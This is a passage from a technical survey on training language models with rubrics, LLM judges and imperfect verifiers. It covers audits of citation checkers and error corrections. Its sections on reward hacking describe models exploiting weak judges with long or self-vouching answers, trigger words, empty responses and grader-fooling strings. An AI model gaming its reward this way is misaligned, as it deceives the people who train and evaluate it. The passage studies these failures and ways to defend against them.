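| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates each response | 23.9% |
| Judge rates each response against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
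| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. The exact weights of the rubric's criteria seem to matter little. In another test, removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

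GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so part of the 31% gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The gain on GPQA does not have this problem, because GPQA questions have known answers, but that gain is much smaller.

A fixed rubric can also miss the difference that matters between two responses. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the judge list how two responses differ and then write weighted criteria for those differences. For the bicarbonate replies, the obvious difference is the dose. The judge scores each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program takes the weighted average. Comparing every pair among 16 responses would take 120 comparisons, so the system picks one response at random and compares it with each of the other 15.

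Judges can favour whichever response comes first, so in their tests Jia and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. On four benchmarks of responses with known preferences, the method averaged 89.4%. The same judge averaged 86.1% when it scored responses one at a time, and the best conventional reward model averaged 84.3%.

The method also helped in training. A model trained with the reward model averaged 68.4% across five benchmarks, compared with 69.4% for single scores and 71.3% for pairwise comparison. More than two-thirds of the gain over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, so it is unclear how widely the improvement applies.

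### Rewarding the probability of an expert's text

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, train without a judge. In their method, VeriFree, the model reasons about a question and stops before its final answer. The program inserts the reference answer *y*\* and uses its probability as the reward,

*R* = π(*y*\* | *x*, *z*),

where *x* is the question, *z* is the reasoning and π is the model's own probability. Suppose that after some line of reasoning about the kennel problem, the model would answer 147 nine times out of ten. VeriFree gives that reasoning a reward of 0.9. Exact matching would give it 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so the average is the same, but VeriFree removes the luck of the draw. The two are equivalent only if exactly one string counts as right.

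The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a seven-token reference has a probability of 48%, and a 200-token reference has a probability of less than one in a billion. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, note that VeriFree used only references shorter than seven tokens. Their method averages the token probabilities instead. If one token's probability in a three-token reference rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product becomes five times larger, but the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the average that the model reaches without reasoning, so that easily guessed references give little reward.

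With Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for rule-based rewards, 52.0% for a method with a trained verifier and 49.4% for VeriFree. But those benchmarks mostly have short, definite answers, so the results are little evidence of how well these methods would work on essays or reports.

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tried such rewards on longer texts, including mathematical proofs. Training with VeriFree's reward made no progress, because the probability of the whole reference was practically zero. The logarithm of the probability worked better, since it remains a usable number for long texts. But it only matched ordinary fine-tuning on the references, and the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing, so the model was in effect learning to reproduce the expert's text.

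A reward of this kind also penalises good alternatives. If a model plans to explain square numbers with rectangles of coins, an expert's explanation about pairs of divisors becomes less probable, so the plan gets a lower reward, no matter how well it would suit a twelve-year-old.

### When the judge gives undeserved credit

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the response's true quality plus the judge's bias plus random noise. The biases include favoring long answers, flattery and responses that claim to be correct. Any of these biases can lead to reward hacking.

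Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics in medicine and science, using as the judge either GPT-4o-mini, as Gunjal and colleagues had, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

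| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Between steps 200 and 450, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench.

The errors were of three kinds, in similar numbers. For example, if a criterion says a reply should recommend about 150 mEq of bicarbonate over the first four hours, a judge may accept a reply that gives the dose but not the time. It may also infer the figure from advice to start with a small dose, or accept a general discussion of bicarbonate because the topic is right. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger judge makes fewer of these errors but does not remove their causes.

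Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. They sample responses from the model with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability the same model assigns to those responses without the rubric. As long as this probability rises, the model is learning to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's reward gave no signal to stop.

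A program can also make some of the judge's decisions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the criteria for an image question between two checks. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position, a model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. A judge model handles the other criteria. The extractor is not given the target, so it cannot copy it, and the judge is not given the image, so it cannot answer the question itself.

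Training this way beat ordinary answer checking by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, with three different training sets. Protection against responses designed to fool the grader was modest. On those responses, the grader wrongly gave credit on 18.0% of criteria, compared with 21.2% when a model did all the checking.

To guard against responses that vouch for their own accuracy, *OPD Before RL* (2026) requires the judge to quote the lines that support each criterion about content. A response that only claims to be accurate has no such lines. But a response that states a wrong dose does give the judge a line to quote, so the judge can't catch the error unless it knows the dose is wrong.

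### When a response meets the criteria and is still poor

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge with the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it could see the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it could not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

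Data from one paper suggest that rubrics mostly reward what a response contains. In that data, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. People can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also attributes part of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a model miss the decision that matters and make up the points with easy, less important items, as reply A did. The researchers tested this on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

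Their remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. If *W* is the total weight of a group and *q* is 1 for each criterion that the response meets and 0 otherwise, the score is

Σₖ (*Wₖ* ∏ᵢ *qᵢ*) / Σₖ *Wₖ*,

where the product runs over the criteria in group *k*. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric has one group for the formula, the working and the dose, and another for the explanation. Reply A then falls from 47% to zero, and B scores 4/17, or 24%. But if the formula and working form one group and the dose and explanation another, both replies keep their original scores. Someone has to know which criteria belong together, so the grouping itself stores a medical judgement.

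The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. Coverage is the HealthBench score on each question's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
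| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Judge gives one score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The full method recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. Letting the judge give one overall score, without grouping, is much simpler to set up and did just as well, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding. Fine-tuning on example responses from the same data set reached 66.3 on appropriateness, better than no training, but lost five points on GPQA Diamond.

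Length may still have caused the drop. The paper concludes that it did not, because answers 42% shorter were no more appropriate, but the trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one, so even the shortened answers were more than twice the original length. To the message "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

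The judges that found these declines are also models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model cannot learn to exploit a fixed list. It defends comparisons by model judges, arguing that a judge with a fixed bias cannot make one score fall while another rises. That holds for a constant bias, but a judge that dislikes long answers will lower scores more as answers get longer. Neither study had people compare the trained and untrained models' answers, so the evidence shows that scores can rise while other models' opinions fall, but not whether patients or doctors would agree with those models.

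### Creative writing and disagreement about taste

Human ratings are available for fiction, and they are more encouraging. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write stories, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, at a cost of just under $500. Their rubric awards up to 100 points for qualities such as character and pacing, and subtracts points for ten kinds of fault. Each group of the model's stories also included one by a human author, so that the model could learn from something better than its own work. In a blind comparison, readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's and rated them about as highly as those of a model three times as large.

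The researchers had to revise the rubric. Models trained on the positive qualities wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. Very short stories scored too well because they had fewer sentences to fault, so the reward now shrinks when a story is much too short. These changes improved the stories enough for readers to notice, but each one addressed a fault that someone had already seen.

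Fiction is also one area where rubric training did not backfire in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Training with the same weighted sum that failed in medicine raised appropriateness in writing tasks by 16 points, and judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model. The researchers do not know why, but they suggest that the model may work extra material into a text rather than adding it at the end.

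Model judges are less dependable when they compare human writing with a model's. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a common way of scoring stories with a model against known preferences. The method chose the preferred story in 94% of pairs where models wrote both stories, but in only 54% of pairs with one human author, which is close to guessing. This could reflect a bias towards models' style, or human stories may be harder to judge. Either way, developers should not use such scores to claim that a model writes as well as people do. In POLARIS's rankings, Gemini 3 Flash placed GPT-5.4 above the human authors.

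*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a judge to explain its preferences, so readers can see its criteria and object to them. Explanations alone are not a safeguard, since Huang and colleagues found that small judges that write out their reasoning are easier to fool.

Human experts disagree too, so no judge can match all of them. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their panel's members agreed with medical and science graders about as well as such graders agree with each other. A rubric hides this disagreement, because a criterion that requires about 150 mEq gives no credit to a doctor who would have chosen another dose. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a model to turn one expert grader's reviews of short stories into a rubric for a weaker judge, so if the method works, the judge learns that grader's taste.

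Writing separate guidelines for different kinds of request is one partial remedy. Jia and colleagues found that this raised agreement with people's preferences from 80.9% to 82.3% on a varied set of Chinese requests. Separate guidelines cannot help when two competent people want different things from the same request.

### Whether rubrics extend verification or only move the problem

In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) expect rubrics to become "the enduring bridge between human intentions and machine behavior". The case for this is strong in some respects. Most professional work has parts that an outsider can check, such as whether a medical reply names the right dose. A rubric sets those parts out as explicit criteria, which a small judge model can apply and a doctor can correct. Gunjal and colleagues also found that models learn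 more from rubrics than from a bare rating.

The opposing view is that a rubric still lacks a ground truth in two places, because someone has to decide which criteria make an answer good and a judge has to decide whether the response meets them. Exact matching is a special case of the rubric formula, but that does not answer the objection. In matching, *c* comes from a program that compares the answer with a stored one, while in most rubrics it is a model's opinion.

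On present evidence, the objection holds for criteria that require judgement and for whether the list of criteria is complete, but it is overstated for criteria that check a definite fact. A rubric made mostly of such factual criteria is close to a set of reference answers, while one that asks whether a reply is clear or persuasive is closer to a general instruction.

A long training run could settle much of the argument. At several points, experts who had no part in writing the rubrics would compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, without knowing which was which. If their preference for the trained model kept growing with the rubric score, rubrics would have extended verification to that kind of work. If it levelled off or reversed while the score kept rising, the model would have learned only to satisfy the rubric and the judge. The comparison should include a model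 fine-tuned on good answers, since such a model did better on appropriateness in medicine. Where results can be measured, such as whether a tutoring model leaves students able to solve more problems on their own, they would be better evidence than preferences.

Research is harder to judge this way because the results may take decades. A rubric for a research plan can include checks for a control group or a large enough sample, but it can't list what makes a question worth asking. Valiant's conjecture about VP and VNP took 47 years to prove, and no grader in 1979 could have checked what it would lead to. Developers already use rubric rewards to train models to write research plans, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite a concern from that work that gains under a model's own grading may not hold up under a stronger judge. The stronger judge's grade would still be only a prediction of how the research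 will turn out.

A developer could test a rubric on old proposals whose results are now known. But the judge model's training data probably includes those results, so it might favour the successful proposals from memory. Using proposals written after the training data ends would avoid this, but the developer would have to wait to see how they turn out.

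## Testing a substitute check before relying on it

Judge models, rubrics, test suites and similarity scores all stand in for a stored correct answer. A developer can find out how well one of them does this job on a particular task in five steps:

1. Write down what a pass is meant to show.
2. Collect responses that experts have labelled, including wrong ones that are hard to detect.
3. Measure how often the check accepts wrong responses, rejects right ones and returns no verdict, with a confidence interval for each rate.
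4. Give the check empty responses and responses written to fool it.
5. Measure again after using the check to select responses or train a model.

### What a pass is meant to show

Omni-MATH's faulty reference answer listed four pairs of integers but missed (9, 2). A program that tested each listed pair would confirm all four but would not detect that one was missing. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) calls this the completeness blind spot and proposes grading verifiers by what their verdicts are based on.

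| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own statement | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the question or code | The response follows the rules |
| L2 | An independent fact, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answer is right |
| L3 | A formal system that can always decide one property | The answer is right and nothing is missing, for that property |
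| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout the domain |
| L5 | A system that decides every property | Impossible without restrictions |

An answer from a second language model does not count as an independent fact, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Parts of one system can also have different levels. For example, Yin rates Lean's check of a proof L4, but rates a formal statement that a language model wrote L0.

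Yin argues that questions about the open world, such as a medical diagnosis, cannot get beyond L2. Checking a research report can therefore show at most that the checked claims are right, not that the report includes everything important.

A check's error rate has to be measured, even when its level is known. Math-Verify and o3 compared answers with the same reference answers, but when the two disagreed, people sided with o3 in 94% of the cases they could settle.

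### Labelled cases, including hard ones

Wrong cases are easy to make by altering right ones, as Xin did with reference answers, but they may not resemble the errors that models make on longer tasks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a system that looks for facts missing from AI-written clinical notes. The system flagged 45 of 87 notes in which a panel had confirmed an omission. In 34 of those 45, it named a fact that matched the panel's finding under a loose comparison of wording, and in 26 under a stricter one.

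A judge model can flag a bad answer for the wrong reason, which can look like a success. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judge models had to find answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. One model caught 76% and another 62% when any objection counted, but their rates fell to 24% and 33% when the objection had to name the clause and give the right reason. The program that scored those reasons agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies, so the audit's scoring needs checking too.

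Experts should also label a random sample of the responses the check will receive. A set of mostly hard cases shows where the check fails, but it overstates the average error rate and doesn't show what share of responses are right.

### How rare right answers lower precision

Suppose a check accepts 90% of right responses and 5% of wrong ones, and 5% of all responses are right. Out of 2,000 responses, 100 are right, and the check accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 1,900 wrong ones. So only 90 of the 185 responses it accepts, or about 49%, are right.

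This is the same calculation as Iyengar's ceiling on selection, applied to all the responses instead of those to one problem. If half the responses were right, the same check would have a precision of 95%, so a developer who tests it on a balanced set and then uses it on hard problems will trust it far too much.

Uncertainty about the false-positive rate matters just as much. If the 5% estimate came from a check that accepted 5 of 100 wrong responses, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If 5% of responses are correct, precision could be from about 30% to 69%. Even a check that accepts none of 300 wrong responses could have a true false-positive rate of about 1%.

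### Adding a second check

A developer can require a response to pass two checks. The table shows the results of this rule for the same 2,000 responses, with a second check that has the same error rates as the first. The correlation is between the two checks' verdicts, measured separately for right and wrong responses.

| Second check | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Precision |
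|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| Independent errors | 81 | about 5 | 94% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | about 86 | about 50 | 63% |
| Always the same verdict | 90 | 95 | 49% |

In practice, AI judges are far from independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models together provide about as much information as two independent votes. Iyengar warns that when judges share blind spots, adding more of them can make a wrong response more likely to pass a majority vote.

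Can a developer detect shared errors without labels? Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, use a partial test. For verifiers *i*, *j* and *k*, let Σᵢⱼ be the covariance between two sets of verdicts, and let *T*ᵢⱼₖ be the average product of all three verdicts' deviations from their means. If their errors are independent, the ratio

*T*ᵢⱼₖ / Σᵢⱼ

depends only on *k*, so it should be the same for every pair *i* and *j*. Variation in the ratio reveals dependence, and FUSE adjusts each verifier's threshold to reduce it. An older method that simply assumed independence did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 comparisons. But verifiers that always give the same verdict also produce a constant ratio. The test can therefore miss a mistake that they all share, and only outside labels will reveal it.

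### An audit of citation checkers

References are one part of a research report that a program can check. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested citation checkers on 2,526 references, of which 1,036 were real. The rest were invented or altered, for example by changing a word in the title or swapping the authors. The checkers are meant to flag false references, so a false positive in this study is a real reference flagged as false.

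In one experiment, researchers looked up each title in three databases and changed only the rule for combining the results. The right-hand column assumes that 2% of references are false, which they consider realistic for conference papers.

| Rule for flagging a reference | False references flagged | Real references flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2% |
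| At least two have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4% |
| All three have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9% |
| bibtex-updater, a separate program | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |

Requiring all three databases to lack a match cut the false-positive rate from 0.729 to 0.049, because each database lacks many real papers. But it also cut recall from 0.835 to 0.251. If somebody changes the authors or venue of a real paper, its title still appears in the databases. bibtex-updater looks for these mismatched details as well as missing papers. The researchers developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

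bibtex-updater could not decide on 154 of the 1,119 references in the main test set, and the table counts these as unflagged. Leaving them out raises recall to 99.2%, with false alarms at 5.6%. Counting them as flags gives 98.7% and 14.0%. The same program can look mediocre or excellent depending on this choice, so an audit should report the undecided share and the results with and without those cases.

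Running bibtex-updater first and passing only the undecided references to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with search tools worked better than giving the model every reference. The two-stage check caught 99.0% of false references and flagged 3.7% of real ones, counting as flagged any that neither stage could settle. When the model checked every reference and could call bibtex-updater as a tool, it flagged 43.1% of the real ones.

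The choice of checker also depends on which citations count as false. If citing a real paper with the wrong details doesn't count, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the combination. An audit should decide this in its first step, and conferences have not agreed on the answer.

These rates also change over time. Claude Opus 4.7, working without tools, flagged 7.2% of real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, most of which came out after its training data ended.

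A real reference may still fail to support the sentence that cites it, and verifiers disagree much more about this. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared three verifiers on 300 cited sentences. They largely agreed on which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another rated it as supported 60% to 80% of the time. A report's "unsupported rate" therefore means little unless the author names the verifier.

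### Empty and deliberately bad responses

Ordinary wrong responses do not reveal every weakness in a check, so a developer should also test it on an empty response, a single punctuation mark, a confident opening with nothing after it, a copy of the question, and a good answer to a different question. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols and stock openings raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

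Testing a judge against a fixed list of tricks is not enough, because a model in training can find others. In one set of training runs, 5 of 10 collapsed on MATH problems, mostly because the model learned to submit nothing. Training the judge to reject known tricks cut its average number of false positives during later runs from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. After repairing a judge, people should therefore search for new tricks instead of repeating the old test.

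### Choosing the best of many responses

Iyengar's ceiling on selection is the verifier's precision on a single problem, but over a set of problems, extra attempts can make the result worse. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on 500 easy problems and 1% of the time on 500 hard ones. The system samples until the check from the earlier example accepts a response, and returns nothing if it reaches the limit on attempts first.

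| Maximum attempts | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 | 35 | 240 |
| 4 | 481 | 108 | 373 |
| 10 | 517 | 209 | 307 |
| 100 | 559 | 440 | 119 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the best limit is four attempts. By then the system has returned an answer to nearly every easy problem. Further attempts go mostly to hard problems, where 85% of accepted responses are wrong.

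Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 once they accounted for the harm from false positives. On two sets of programming problems, weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. Resampling a weak model therefore could not always match one attempt from a strong model, regardless of the number of samples.

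When a system returns the response that a verifier scores highest, accuracy can fall as it draws more samples, even if a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. Suppose one response in 200 is wrong but earns the highest possible score. The chance of drawing at least one such response is about 5% with 10 samples, 39% with 100, and over 99% with 1,000. This would explain the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 samples.

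For large *n*, the result therefore depends on how the verifier treats the few responses it scores highest. Gupta and Joshi cite a proof that tests with few samples cannot predict this. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the result also depends on the model, since the average quality of the chosen response may stop rising if good responses are too rare.

The same problem arises when a verifier guides a solution one step at a time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* warns that small errors can build up into complete failure. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a fatal mistake, about 36% of 50-step solutions will avoid one.

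Extra samples do not remove unsound reasoning either. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic scores with manual checks of the solutions. The gap between the two remained at every sample count tested and was larger on harder benchmarks.

A stronger model can also make an old audit misleading. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong responses but 83% of a stronger model's. A developer who changes the model should test the verifier again, even if the verifier has not changed.

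### Random errors in training

In training, an acceptance rate for wrong responses that would ruin selection may do little harm. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues analyse errors that occur at random. A right response receives an average reward of *R*, the verifier's recall, and a wrong one receives *f*, its false-positive rate. Subtracting the group's average leaves only the difference,

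*J* = *R* − *f*.

If *J* is positive, training makes right answers more likely. If it is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The check that was correct in only 49% of its acceptances has a *J* of 0.85, so it could still train a model well if its errors are random.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. Their backward correction makes the average reward right again when both error rates are known. The standard formula replaces each reward *r* with

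(*r* − *f*) / (*R* − *f*).

For the same check, an acceptance is worth 1.12 and a rejection −0.06 after correction. Right responses then average 0.9 × 1.12 − 0.1 × 0.06, or about 1, and wrong ones average about 0. The forward correction changes the weights in the update and needs only the false-negative rate. A small model can estimate this rate during training by rechecking some of the answers a rule rejected.

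The usual training algorithm cancels the backward correction if it then divides by the group's standard deviation, so El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also change that step. They tested one reward model on 747 right and 747 wrong solutions, and it accepted 2% of the wrong ones but rejected 39% of the right ones. Correcting for these errors, in a version of the algorithm without the division, raised a small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. They made the wrong solutions by changing numbers in right ones, so the error rates may be different for the Llama model's own mistakes.

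Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when wrong reference answers came from the model's own errors, even when it used the true error rates.

Rad and colleagues predict that random errors in the check mainly slow training down. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this with two small Qwen models and found that the loss of accuracy persisted even with many more responses per problem. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors lower the final accuracy when training also penalises changes from the original model. Rad and colleagues' prediction is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary run, which has limited compute and often includes such a penalty.

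### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors depend on something in the question or response, such as a word or a format, so their rate can change as a model learns.

Egashira and colleagues showed this with a verifier that accepted any decimal answer within a set percentage of the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Accuracy stopped improving because almost every response earned the full reward. The researchers then halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors in only one direction. This lowered the initial error rate but made the final accuracy worse, probably because the reward pushed the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

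The outcome with trigger words depended on the behaviour that came with them. When the verifier accepted anything containing "Certainly", the models added the word and kept their mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off too early. The imitation code that came with "python" replaced correct working, which is why that run collapsed. The researchers measure this difference with the conditional advantage,

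*C*(*t*) = (1/|*Sₜ*|) Σ *A*\*(*y*),

where *Sₜ* is the set of responses *y* that contain trigger *t*, and *A*\* is the advantage each would have under a perfect verifier. Common triggers with a negative *C* led to collapse, while common ones with a positive *C* usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative *C* tended to die out.

Before training, a developer can use the labelled sample to find which features the wrongly accepted responses share, and to estimate how common each feature is among all responses and whether responses with it are better or worse than average. If a feature is common and responses with it are worse than average, the developer has reason to repair the verifier first, even if the verifier's overall error rate is low.

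Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. For open-ended tasks, the closest substitute for a perfect verifier is a group of experts, who cannot grade half of a training run. They can instead label a small random sample of newly accepted responses at regular intervals, and the developer can stop the run when the share of wrong responses starts to rise.
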